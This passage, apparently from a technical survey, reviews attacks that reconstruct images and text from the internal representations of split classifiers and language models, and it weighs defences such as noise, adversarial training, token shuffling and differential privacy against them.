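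Zhang et al. and *DRAG* (2025) search with diffusion models trained on much broader collections of pictures. This makes missing pictures less of a problem, but each candidate takes more computation to generate.

### Making the search space larger again

Progressive feature optimisation, an attack that Qiu and colleagues published in August 2025, deliberately gives up some of the advantage of a small space. It first adjusts StyleGAN's inputs, as GLASS does. It then cuts the generator after its first block and adjusts the numbers that pass through the cut, along with the style numbers. Repeating this after each later block lets the search gradually reach pictures that no setting of the original inputs would produce.

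More freedom also lets the search drift towards unrealistic pictures. Qiu and colleagues therefore keep the sum of the absolute changes to the numbers at each stage below a fixed radius. They tested both parts at the middle of three cuts.

| Search | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's inputs only | 24.52 | 0.168 |
| Internal numbers too, without a limit | 24.45 | 0.207 |
| Internal numbers too, with the limit | 27.43 | 0.118 |

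At this cut, the larger space helped only when movement within it was restricted. At the earliest cut, where the latent determines more of the picture, it helped even without the restriction (32.18 decibels against 28.29). A search therefore seems able to use more freedom when the latent determines more of the picture.

The attack uses 20,000 steps per picture. Qiu and colleagues name its computing cost as a key limitation, but give no timings.

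### A bound on one attempt

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) analysed the size of the search space mathematically in *Query-Efficient Model Inversion Attacks*. Their attack, QE-MIA, performs training-data inversion, so it has no latent of a particular photograph to match.

They start from Fano's inequality, which also appears in Samuelson's argument. Suppose that a search can reach N equally likely pictures, that the classifier's output gives I bits about the right one, and that the generator can draw the right one with probability q. Then the chance of an exact hit in one attempt is at most

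q (I + 1) / log₂ N.

For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits each, log₂ N is 6,272. If the output gives 1 bit of information about the digit, one attempt at searching the pixels succeeds at most 0.032% of the time. A generator with 100 inputs of 8 bits each has log₂ N = 800, which raises the limit to 0.25% if it can draw every digit. If it can draw only one digit in ten, the limit drops to 0.025%, which is lower than the limit for searching the pixels.

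The formula is only a guide, because real pictures are far from equally likely and an attack can do much worse than the upper limit.

In the experiments, the attack did work best at an intermediate size, when it searched 13 to 15 of the 18 sets of style numbers in the StyleGAN that Xu and colleagues used. With fewer, it could not use the generator's full range. Earlier attacks with smaller search spaces and weaker generators also did worse.

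QE-MIA needed an average of 219 queries for a successful result on one face classifier. PPA, the strongest earlier attack, needed about 685, and two others needed more than 10,000. Across their experiments, Xu and colleagues report 60% to 70% fewer queries. The reduction comes from both the choice of search space and a more efficient way of picking the best candidates, which takes one query per candidate.

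These numbers do not apply to feature inversion, which has to find one particular photograph, whereas many different pictures can make a classifier recognize a person. The query counts also include backward passes through the network, so they measure a white-box attacker's computing time.

### What a smaller victim latent changes

A smaller latent mostly affects the decoder's first layer. Based on the layer sizes Dosovitskiy and Brox list, their decoder for AlexNet's 1,000 class scores has about 40 million weights, and the same design for a latent of 4,096 values has about 53 million. But the later layers, which enlarge a small grid into a picture, do most of the arithmetic, and their size depends on the picture. In a plain implementation, the decoder for the smaller latent needs only about 1.5% fewer multiplications per picture. The reduction is probably even smaller for attacks built on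 Stable Diffusion, where a large generator follows the first layers.

A smaller latent saves the attacker most on storage. Keeping 68,410 latents from ResNet-50's second stage at 32 bits per value takes about 220 gigabytes, while the pooled latents of the same photographs take 0.56 gigabytes. The attacker can easily do without this saving, since 220 gigabytes fits on an ordinary disk.

A smaller latent need not change the number of queries, because each photograph still goes through the encoder once. If the latent is smaller because the engineers cut the network later, every query runs more layers. A white-box search must also backpropagate through those layers at every step, so each step takes more computation. Adding a narrow layer at the same cut changes the computation per step very little.

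A smaller latent may in principle be easier to match, since more pictures match a shorter list of numbers, but the right picture is harder to find among them. Li and colleagues found that the search also became less reliable at deep cuts, where the grid is small and the search tends to settle on a poor match.

GLASS++ deals with this by training a network to predict a good starting point from the latent. Once the network is trained, the attacker searches for 8,000 steps per picture instead of 20,000. At the fifth of six blocks, GLASS++ reached a PSNR of 16.1 decibels, compared with 13.0 for GLASS. A plain decoder also reached 16.1, so the search did not improve PSNR at that depth, but it did improve LPIPS (0.293 against 0.377).

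When a latent has more preimages, an attacker also has more reason to sample several images from it and compare them. Sampling five with Perera and colleagues' method takes 100 evaluations of the flow network. The latent's size limits fidelity, so the attacker cannot recover some details, however much computing they use.

A decoder fits one encoder and one cut, so if engineers replace the latent with a smaller one, an attacker who relies on a trained decoder generally has to collect new pairs of inputs and latents and train again. The same would happen if engineers changed the latent without shrinking it.

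### The closest experiments

Ren and colleagues trained FIA-Flow at four depths of ResNet-50, with the same number of pairs and the same training schedule for each. Each later latent has half as many values as the one before.

| Cut | Size relative to the first | PSNR | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage | 1 | 30.01 | 70.1% |
| Third stage | 1/2 | 29.65 | 69.8% |
| Fourth stage | 1/4 | 26.29 | 63.4% |
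| Fifth stage | 1/8 | 20.31 | 18.0% |

With the same resources, the attacker reconstructed worse images from smaller latents. The first halving lowered image quality by 0.4 decibels and the last by 6, so size alone is a poor explanation. The smaller latents also came from deeper layers, which had discarded more of the information the classifier did not need.

Perera and colleagues cut ConvNeXt at the same point throughout their JPEG test. Compressing the latents lowered their method's PSNR from 20.78 to 16.78 decibels and raised its LPIPS from 0.171 to 0.353. The test separates the effect of compression from that of depth, but JPEG reduces the data sent without giving the decoder fewer inputs, and they report no separate training time for this test. The narrow layers that Xia and colleagues inserted come closer to a test of size, but they too measured only the reconstruction error.

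Research on text has the same gap. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) tested bottlenecks of 256, 512 and 1,024 values in language models split between a device and a server. Attackers recovered more of the text through the wider bottlenecks, but the comparison doesn't include the resources the attacks required.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) compared commercial and open text embeddings of different lengths. The one with 1,536 values gave the most exact recoveries, but on paraphrased instructions, the recovered text overlapped more with the original for an embedding with 768 values than for one with 1,024 (24.4 against 13.8). The models differ in more than length, and the paper recommends a test that varies length within a single model.

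For such a test on images, an experimenter would insert narrow layers of several widths at the same cut in one network, then count the pairs and training hours an attack needs at each width to reach a given LPIPS. If the reasoning above is right, the attack would need more of both as the layer narrows, until no amount of training could reach the target.

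## Why can text often be recovered exactly when images cannot?

Attacks on ordinary image classifiers return a picture that resembles the original. Attacks on language models often return the original text, word for word.

A language model splits its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. If a device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest, the hidden states that the device sends to the server are the latent. In the decoder-only design that most chatbots use, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The last token's state therefore depends on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

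### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a language model almost surely gives different prompts different last-token states. The proof assumes that the model starts from random weights and trains for a finite number of gradient descent steps, and it covers every prompt up to the model's maximum length. The paper credits *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) with an earlier proof for untrained models.

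The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and measures the gap between their last-token states r in a model with weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The two prompts collide when h is zero. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. To show that h is not zero everywhere, we need only one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can pass the last token straight through. If they differ earlier, the weights can make the last position copy the token where they first differ. Random weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

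The result still holds after training. A gradient descent step is also an analytic map, and almost everywhere it stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening any region. The starting weights that would lead to a collision therefore also have zero volume.

The proof does not cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. An engineer could also cause collisions deliberately by giving two tokens the same embedding.

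Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. For a harder test, they added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. In Gemma 3 1B, they found no collisions among the resulting 343 billion pairs.

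### One token at a time

The recovery procedure SipIt needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs tokens from the vocabulary through the model until one reproduces that state. The attacker then keeps this token and repeats the search at the second position, and so on.

There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 GPT-2 tokens, but checking one position at a time takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the attack did not depend on assumptions about plausible English.

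Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant on GPT-2 that commits to a token only after finishing the search at that position. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most of the errors were common function words, which have many close neighbours in the vocabulary. In a comparison on 100 of these prompts, SipIt's published code recovered all of them and was 47 times faster than the more accurate setting.

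Their attacker could also tell when a recovery had failed, without seeing the original. A wrong token leaves a mismatch in the state that grows at later positions. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones. This check doesn't work for photographs, since Shu's searches on ResNet-18 found pictures that matched the latent closely but looked nothing like the original.

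### Why the procedure fails on photographs

Prompts and 8-bit photographs are both finite in number, so finiteness alone doesn't explain the difference. At ResNet-50's input size, there are 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible photographs. A similar proof might work for a smooth image encoder, although Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

One difference is the size of the latent relative to its input. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 values per token, or 24,576 bits at 32 bits each, and identifying a token takes only 15.6 bits. ResNet-50's pooled latent has too few bits to be different for every photograph. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks on the latent from ResNet-50's second stage still return approximations, even though it has 21 times as many bits as the photograph.

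The more likely explanation is that an image attacker has no short list of candidates to check. The number of possible 16-by-16-pixel patches is about 1,850 digits long. A computer could try all 16.8 million possible colours of a single pixel, but an image encoder's outputs do not bring in new pixels one at a time. Each filter in ResNet-50's first layer covers 7 by 7 pixels and moves two pixels at a time, so even an attacker who had already recovered everything above and to the left would face four new pixels at each step, with 2⁹⁶ possible combinations of colours.

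Exact recovery of an image is easy when the attacker has a short list of candidates. Someone who suspects that a photograph is one of a million public ones can run them all through the encoder and look for an identical latent. Jacobsen and colleagues recovered photographs almost perfectly without such a list, because their network could be reversed by subtraction.

*Inverting the Hidden* (2026) attacks models that take both pictures and text. For text, it maps the hidden state at each position to a token in the vocabulary. For pictures, it needs to train a separate reconstruction network. This fits the explanation, but it is not a controlled test, because text and pictures differ in more than the number of candidates.

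### How far apart the states are

The theorem guarantees that two states differ, but not by how much. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, defines the separation margin m of a set of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their states. If rounding or noise moves each state by less than m/2, no two states can merge, because together they would have to cover the whole gap. Larger movements can merge them. Rounding d values to multiples of a step δ moves a state by at most √d × δ/2, so the states are certain to stay distinct if

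δ < m/√d.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 values per state, so √d is 64. For the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found at its last layer, any step below 0.0097 is safe. At the first layer, the limit is about 0.000016.

Von Strauss checked for collisions in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. There were none with the original 16-bit values or after rounding to 8 bits, but after rounding to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding used one step size for a whole layer, set by its largest value, so a few outliers could make it very coarse. A better scheme might avoid some of these collisions. Von Strauss also reports that the state moves less per changed token in longer prompts. This may be partly because the calculation divides by the number of differences,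 and two unrelated long prompts differ at nearly every position.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but stored numbers have finite precision. At 32 bits per value, Llama-3.1-8B's last-token state has 131,072 bits. There are more possible 8,000-token prompts than possible states of that size, so some prompts must share the same state.

Even if two prompts have the same last state, that doesn't stop an attacker who has the states at every position. SipIt tolerates any error smaller than half the gap between the states that the candidate tokens would produce at that position. It recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Llama-3.1-8B and from Mistral 7B after the models' weights were rounded to 4 bits. Onoo and colleagues also recovered many input tokens from heavily perturbed states in the lower and middle layers of language models. Enough noise can stop an attack. In Bell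 (2026), *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, a trained attack recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts from clean states and none under one noise scheme, but that scheme greatly reduced usefulness.

### When only one vector leaves the device

A text classifier may average its token states, send only the last one, or reduce them to a few scores, rather than release them all. Two 32-bit scores can identify a sequence of at most four GPT-2 tokens. The last state alone still determines the prompt in theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

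When a single vector represents the whole text, the attacker can no longer check one position at a time, so exact recovery should become harder as the text gets longer. Earlier work on these vectors, called sentence embeddings, found that it does. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained one network to guess the text and another to correct the guess. After each correction, the attacker embeds the new text and compares its vector with the target. The table shows how often the recovered text was exactly right. In the last column, the attack kept several candidate texts at each round.

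| Embedding model | Average length in tokens | First guess | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 | 0% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The attack still recovered most of the words in the longer texts. When clinical notes were cut to 32 tokens, it recovered only 26% of them exactly but 89% of the patients' full names, which were invented for the test.

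*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* ran the same kind of attack on newer embeddings, with only five rounds of correction and one candidate at a time. For texts of 60 to 80 characters, the attack recovered 47.4% of health questions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Health questions often begin with the same phrases, which may make them easier to guess.

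When an encoder averages its states, a small alphabet is not enough to show that the input can be recovered exactly. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) reports that no two sampled DNA sequences had the same averaged embedding, but cautions that this does not establish whether the embeddings can be inverted.

### Counting tokens and counting documents

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much text a server could recover from GPT-2 when the first six of its twelve layers ran on the client's machine. The client's model had been fine-tuned (trained further) on 128 documents, and the attacker had either the public weights of the client's layers or the fine-tuned ones. The attacker fitted a linear map from hidden states to tokens on 32 public documents, then listed 32 likely tokens for each position and kept the sequences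 whose recomputed states best matched the observed ones. During training, the attacker could also use the gradients the server returns, because each one carries a signal about the next token.

The evaluation used 256 other documents of 32 tokens each.

| Attacker's weights | What the attacker sees | Tokens recovered | Documents recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | States | 94.20% | 13.71% |
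| Public | States and gradients | 97.38% | 37.77% |
| Fine-tuned | States | 94.81% | 20.23% |
| Fine-tuned | States and gradients | 98.27% | 58.55% |

Using the gradients raises accuracy by three percentage points per token but nearly triples the number of documents recovered exactly, because a single wrong token makes a document inexact. If errors were independent, 94.2% accuracy per token would recover 0.942³² ≈ 15% of 32-token documents exactly, which is close to the measured figure. Many of the errors were harmless. The first token was wrong in almost half of the reconstructions from states and public weights, and in a third of those cases the only difference was a leading space.

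The document score can also make a defence look better than it is, because a bank statement with one wrong word would count as protected even if every amount were legible. When the client blended each state with a decoy from earlier training data, the attacker recovered at most 1.48% of documents exactly, but still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and at least 94% of the numbers.

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, reports much lower leakage from Mistral 7B. The attack recovered about 59% of tokens when the device ran two layers and 35% when it ran eight. But Cunningham assumes that the server does not have the weights of the device's layers, and concedes that the owner of a public model would have to alter them. SipIt recovered every token from the same family of model when it had the weights, so the 35% probably reflects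 the attacker's lack of weights more than information lost in the layers. Altering the weights slightly may not help much, since an attack using GPT-2's public weights recovered 94% of tokens from the fine-tuned model.

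## Can a latent serve the classifier without revealing the input?

A device can alter a latent before sending it to the server, aiming to make the input harder for an attacker to reconstruct without making the server's label predictions less accurate. In practice, accuracy usually drops somewhat, and the protection often looks weaker against an attack designed specifically for it.

### Adding noise

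The simplest protection adds a random number to every latent value. It works when the differences that determine the label are larger than the differences that identify the picture. The clustered latents of the eight pictures meet this condition: the cats lie between −0.98 and −0.95 and the dogs between 0.95 and 0.98. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 still lets the server tell cats from dogs, because the two groups are 1.9 apart. But the cats are only 0.01 apart, so the noise hides which cat it was. At an early cut the latents have not yet clustered by class, so noise strong enough to hide the picture tends to hide the label too.

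In *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (2022), Yang, Li and colleagues tested noise as a defense on a VGG-16 that classified CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained the network with the noise on so that its later layers could adapt. They scored reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and texture patch by patch and equals 1 for identical pictures.

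After the network's first block, a tenfold increase in noise lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 82.3%. An ordinary decoder's reconstructions still had an SSIM of 0.72, compared with 0.94 without noise. After the third block, the same increase lowered accuracy only from 86.0% to 84.9%, and SSIM was 0.13, compared with 0.40 without noise. Noise therefore reduced accuracy less after the third block, where the latent already revealed less about the input.

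The size of the noise doesn't by itself determine how well it hides the input. An encoder that trains with noise of a fixed size can learn to output larger values, which makes the noise relatively smaller. Noise also averages out over repeated messages. If a camera films a still room and adds fresh noise to each frame's latent, the average of 100 latents has a tenth of the noise of a single one. After 10,000 frames, or about seven minutes of video, the noise in the example above would fall to 0.001, and the server could tell the four cats apart.

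Dropout, a related protection, sets randomly chosen latent values to zero. When Yang and colleagues zeroed 90% of the values after the first block, accuracy was 79.9% and SSIM was still 0.54. Neighbouring values in an early latent largely repeat one another, so the remaining 10% retains much of the picture.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Engineers can also train an encoder to be hard to invert. Xiao, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving and Task-Oriented Representations*, did this with a ResNet-50 that recognised 40 attributes of a face, such as glasses or a smile. They trained a decoder alongside it to play the attacker. In alternating steps, the decoder learned to reconstruct the portraits, and the encoder learned to minimise

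L − λ‖Dec(Z) − X‖²

where L is the classifier's loss, Dec(Z) is the decoder's reconstruction and λ sets how much privacy counts. A worse reconstruction lowers the encoder's loss.

The researchers then trained a fresh decoder as the real attacker and used OpenFace, a face recognition network, to measure how similar its reconstructions were to the originals. Against a strong version of this attacker, the defensive training lowered the similarity from 0.585 to 0.513. The classifier's score fell from 0.641 to 0.612 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stronger settings hurt the classifier much more. In one series, its score fell from 0.631 to 0.255, while the face similarity fell only from 0.631 to 0.502.

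Giving the network a narrower task helped more than the adversarial training. A network that only had to recognise smiles gave a similarity of 0.460 without any protection, and each of its reconstructions looked like an average smiling or non-smiling face.

The most impressive result came from the earliest cut, after the first convolutional layer, where adversarial training lowered the face similarity from 0.98 to 0.36 and left the classifier's score almost unchanged. But 0.36 is probably too favourable, because the server has the rest of the network and can run the remaining layers, then decode their output. That output still predicted the 40 attributes about as well as before, and a decoder that has 40 attributes of a face can usually reconstruct a fairly similar one. When Xiao and colleagues cut and protected the network after its last layer, the similarity was 0.51.

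Xiao and colleagues point out the underlying weakness themselves. By the data processing inequality,

H(X|Dec(Z)) ≥ H(X|Z),

so the uncertainty that remains after seeing one decoder's output can be much larger than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the latent. Training against one decoder raises the left side. Privacy against every attacker depends on the right side.

### An attack built for protected latents

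Yang and colleagues showed how much such a decoder can miss. Their attack needs only black-box access and pictures similar to the victim's. The attacker

1. trains an unprotected copy of the classifier on these pictures,
2. runs each picture through both the protected encoder and the unprotected copy, which gives pairs of protected and clean latents, and
3. trains a network called a distiller to turn the protected latent into the clean one, together with a decoder that turns the distiller's output into a picture.

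They tested this on a ResNet-50 that predicted gender from portraits. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions. In the last three columns, the first number is for an ordinary decoder and the second is for the decoder with the distiller. "Simulated attacker" means adversarial training of the kind Xiao and colleagues used.

| Cut | No protection | Simulated attacker | Noise | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
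| Second block | 0.785 | 0.370, 0.618 | 0.289, 0.500 | 0.416, 0.591 |
| Third block | 0.698 | 0.331, 0.452 | 0.332, 0.415 | 0.370, 0.460 |
| Fourth block | 0.625 | 0.369, 0.417 | 0.364, 0.398 | 0.375, 0.402 |
| Average pooling | 0.551 | 0.405, 0.420 | 0.372, 0.387 | 0.371, 0.396 |
| Fully connected layer | 0.452 | 0.399, 0.397 | 0.376, 0.386 | 0.382, 0.389 |

At the second block, the distiller recovered more than half of the similarity that adversarial training appeared to remove. The distiller reconstructs each photograph from the protected latent alone, so it can't add information about that particular photograph. Either the ordinary decoder left information unused, or the unprotected copy gave the distiller a better prior. The copy did not have to match the victim's network. On CIFAR-10, copies with three different designs all raised SSIM from 0.457 to between 0.67 and 0.68, although they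 classified only 61% to 72% of pictures correctly.

At the deepest cuts, the distiller barely helped. Either the protection had removed the information or this attack was too weak to find it. The values there are all close to 0.4, which may be roughly what a decoder gets by drawing an average face.

Adversarial training can fail to protect the input if it is too weak. On CIFAR-10, the weakest setting left an SSIM of 0.945 after the first block, the same as with no protection. The strongest setting lowered the SSIM to 0.309 for the ordinary decoder, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 76.5%.

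### Removing surplus information

A device might need less noise if it first removed information the classifier doesn't need. This lowers the mutual information I(X;Z), which raises the conditional entropy H(X|Z). Designers have to use stand-ins for I(X;Z). Besides the variational bottleneck described earlier, they have penalised the statistical correlation between picture and latent, and minimised an estimated upper bound on I(X;Z).

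*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) combines three steps. As in JPEG, the device first divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to rapid alternation. It then deletes the 10 coarsest patterns, which JPEG keeps because people notice them most. The encoder trains with a penalty on the distance between the latents of different pictures, which pushes these latents together. Finally, the device adds Gaussian noise.

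The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, cut after its first layer by default. The last column is the mean squared error of a trained decoder.

| Version | Accuracy | Decoder's error |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps, 54 patterns kept | 73.29% | 0.0843 |
| No patterns deleted | 62.73% | 0.0849 |
| No penalty on distance | 74.53% | 0.0835 |
| No noise | 72.74% | 0.0826 |
| All three steps, 41 patterns kept | 69.05% | 0.1497 |
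| All three steps, 32 patterns kept | 36.45% | 0.2337 |
| All three steps, 18 patterns kept | 10.04% | 0.2492 |

Deleting the coarse patterns first gained about 10 points of accuracy while the decoder's error stayed almost the same, which supports the idea behind the design. But accuracy was still far below the 92% that an unprotected VGG11 reached on these pictures in tests by Xia and colleagues. With 18 patterns the classifier was guessing at random, so the error of 0.2492 is roughly what an attacker gets without information. An error of 0.0843 is about a third of that, so the decoder still recovered a lot.

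The noise contributed little, although Deng and colleagues present it as the source of a theoretical guarantee. They set its standard deviation to

σ = det(JᵀJ)^(1/2d) / (e^F √(2πe))

where J is the encoder's Jacobian, d is the number of input values and F is the chosen level of leakage, normally −1. The first factor is the geometric mean of the strengths with which the encoder transmits each direction of the input. If it transmits four directions with a strength of 1, the formula gives noise of 0.66. If one of the four strengths drops to 0.0001, the formula gives 0.066. The other three directions are just as exposed as before, but now have a tenth of the noise. If the encoder discards a direction completely, the formula gives no noise at all, as it would for a Jacobian calculated from the raw picture after the device has deleted some patterns. Deng and colleagues use an approximation based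 on the diagonal of JᵀJ, which avoids the zero but weakens the link to the guarantee.

The distance penalty has a similar weakness. An encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking all its outputs, but the calibrated noise shrinks in proportion, so the server loses no information.

The protection also increased the time to process one face picture from 0.26 to 6.64 milliseconds on data-centre hardware, and a phone would need longer. Deng and colleagues tested it against only one kind of trained decoder, not against attacks that use a distiller or an image generator. Deleting coarse patterns leaves edges and texture, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder could infer plausible brightness and colour from edges alone. An attack with a strong prior might therefore fill in much of what InfoDecom deletes.

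### Shuffling and dropping image tokens

A device that runs the first blocks of a vision transformer can shuffle the tokens, the lists of numbers that represent image patches, before sending them. It can also drop some tokens or merge similar ones. Leggio and colleagues tested all three on ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides a picture into 196 patches.

Shuffling the tokens gives little protection, because an attacker can read each token's position from the token itself. The transformer adds a position signal to each token at the start, and the signal stays with the token. Shuffling doesn't reduce accuracy, because the transformer doesn't use the order in which its tokens arrive. Shuffling does hinder a standard decoder, which expects the patches in order and reached an average SSIM of 0.700 with ordered tokens but 0.246 with shuffled ones.

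An attacker can put 196 shuffled tokens back in order without searching the more than 10^365 possible orders. Leggio and colleagues trained a small network to predict each token's original position. Even a linear predictor was almost always right in the early layers, and a transformer-based one stayed accurate in the deep layers. Once the tokens were back in order, the standard decoder worked about as well as it did on tokens that had never been shuffled.

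Dropping or merging tokens removes information, but accuracy also falls as more tokens disappear. The attack uses another network to estimate the missing tokens from the remaining ones. In one setting, the device ran two blocks and sent 57 tokens instead of 197, counting the class token. Leggio and colleagues chose such settings to balance accuracy and privacy, and the reconstructions from ViT-B/16 became substantially worse only at the later cuts. On a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, the reconstructions' SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every cut, even with many tokens dropped or merged.

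They then proposed a protection that makes shuffling more effective. It removes the position signal from the device's part of the network and retrains that part, one block at a time, so that the whole network gives the same answers as before without changes to the server's part. With shuffled tokens, the attack's SSIM on ViT-B/16 was 0.36 to 0.39 when the network was cut after two to eight blocks, and accuracy was 78.3% to 81.4%. The transformer trained to fill in hidden parts was harder to protect, with an SSIM of 0.50 after eight blocks.

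Training the encoder against a simulated position predictor lowered SSIM further, to between 0.21 and 0.29 for ViT-B/16, but it reduced accuracy by 6 to 13 points. For the other transformer, it reduced accuracy by at most one point and brought SSIM below 0.4 at every cut tested. This training was unstable when the cut came after ten blocks, and Leggio and colleagues left that cut out of the comparison.

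Every part of the attack was retrained on the protected latents, which makes the test fairer than many, but the last step was still a decoder trained on squared error. A generative attack could exploit how neighbouring patches have to fit together, but nobody has yet tested how well this would work.

### Why surviving known attacks is weak evidence

An attacker will use the best attack available, including one that researchers publish after the device has sent its latents. Testing a protection against known attacks can therefore show that it fails but can't prove that it works. Hwang and colleagues call it unsound to rely on such tests alone and note that researchers have already broken several encoders that were supposed to be safe. Proven lower limits on the attacker's reconstruction error could guarantee protection, but the available ones are loose for trained networks or rest on estimates.

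In a recent example, Perera and colleagues protected ConvNeXt's latents with DISCO, a defence that removes the channels it has learned to treat as sensitive. They trained every attack on the protected latents. DISCO lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, from 86.4%. The "outline score" in the table measures how well another model can outline objects in the reconstruction.

| Attack | LPIPS, unprotected | LPIPS, DISCO | Outline score, unprotected | Outline score, DISCO |
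|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple decoder | 0.648 | 0.735 | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| FIA-Flow, five steps | 0.186 | 0.254 | 62.3% | 53.4% |
| Perera and colleagues | 0.171 | 0.227 | 65.9% | 60.2% |

DISCO cuts the outline score by more than half, to under 5%, when the attack is the simple decoder, but by less than 6 points, to 60%, when it is the newest attack. The choice of attack therefore affects the score much more than the protection does, and a designer who tested DISCO only with the simple decoder might wrongly conclude that the objects were safe.

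The newest method also kept its lead over the older ones, and on most measures the lead grew, as it did on the JPEG-compressed latents. With DISCO, its lead on FID, the score for realism, rose from 0.71 to 1.64. So protection can widen the gap between old and new attacks, and testing with old attacks then becomes more misleading as protection gets stronger.

The simple decoder scored only 11.7% on unprotected latents, although they revealed far more. If an attack fails without protection, its failure on protected latents is no evidence that the protection works.

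### Indistinguishable or useful

A proof would avoid the problem of untested attacks, and the strongest kind would show that the latent hardly depends on which picture the device encoded. Differential privacy states this condition exactly. For any two inputs x and x′ and any latent z,

p(z|x) ≤ e^ε p(z|x′),

where a small ε means that seeing the latent barely helps anyone to decide between the two inputs.

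As Hwang and colleagues report, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proved that an encoding cannot satisfy a strong version of this condition and still be useful. A simple case shows why. The server calculates its answer from the latent, so the answer obeys the same limit. If there are k equally common classes, the server's accuracy is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

With two classes and ε = 0.1, accuracy is at most 52.5%, barely better than chance. Reaching 75% accuracy with 1,000 classes requires e^ε to be about 3,000. Someone who thought two photographs equally likely to be the input could then, after seeing one latent, favour one of them by 3,000 to 1.

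Differential privacy works better for statistics about large groups than for latents, because adding or removing one person barely changes a group's total. A latent describes a single photograph, and the label is supposed to change when the photograph does. Adding noise can make a latent differentially private, but how well this protects the photograph depends on the size of ε.

The weaker guarantee that remains is non-invertibility, meaning nobody can reconstruct the input almost exactly from the latent. A latent can meet this standard and still reveal the label, or anything else that can be inferred without a close copy of the input.

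Some researchers choose a condition between the two, metric differential privacy, which hides only the difference between inputs that are close together. But Hwang and colleagues point out that closeness in pixels often has no clear meaning to a person, and that the guarantee requires knowing how much the encoder can magnify a small change, which is very hard to calculate exactly for a neural network.

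### Features that people cannot see

Training-data inversion attacks reconstruct a likeness of a person from a trained model. Many defences against them try to reduce how much the model's internal values depend on its inputs. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested whether this reduction is why the defences work. They measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is near zero for independent quantities and can be estimated from samples. They counted an attack as successful if a separate network recognised the right person in the reconstruction.

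The table compares ResNet-152 classifiers trained on faces. The BiDO defence penalises HSIC, and the TL-DMI defence uses the private pictures to adjust only some of the network's weights.

| Classifier | Attack success | HSIC at four successive layers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| BiDO with a different penalty weight | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |
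| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |

TL-DMI blocked most attacks without lowering HSIC. The version of BiDO that did lower it, at three of the four layers, protected slightly less than the standard version. But HSIC stayed high at the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it fell throughout the network.

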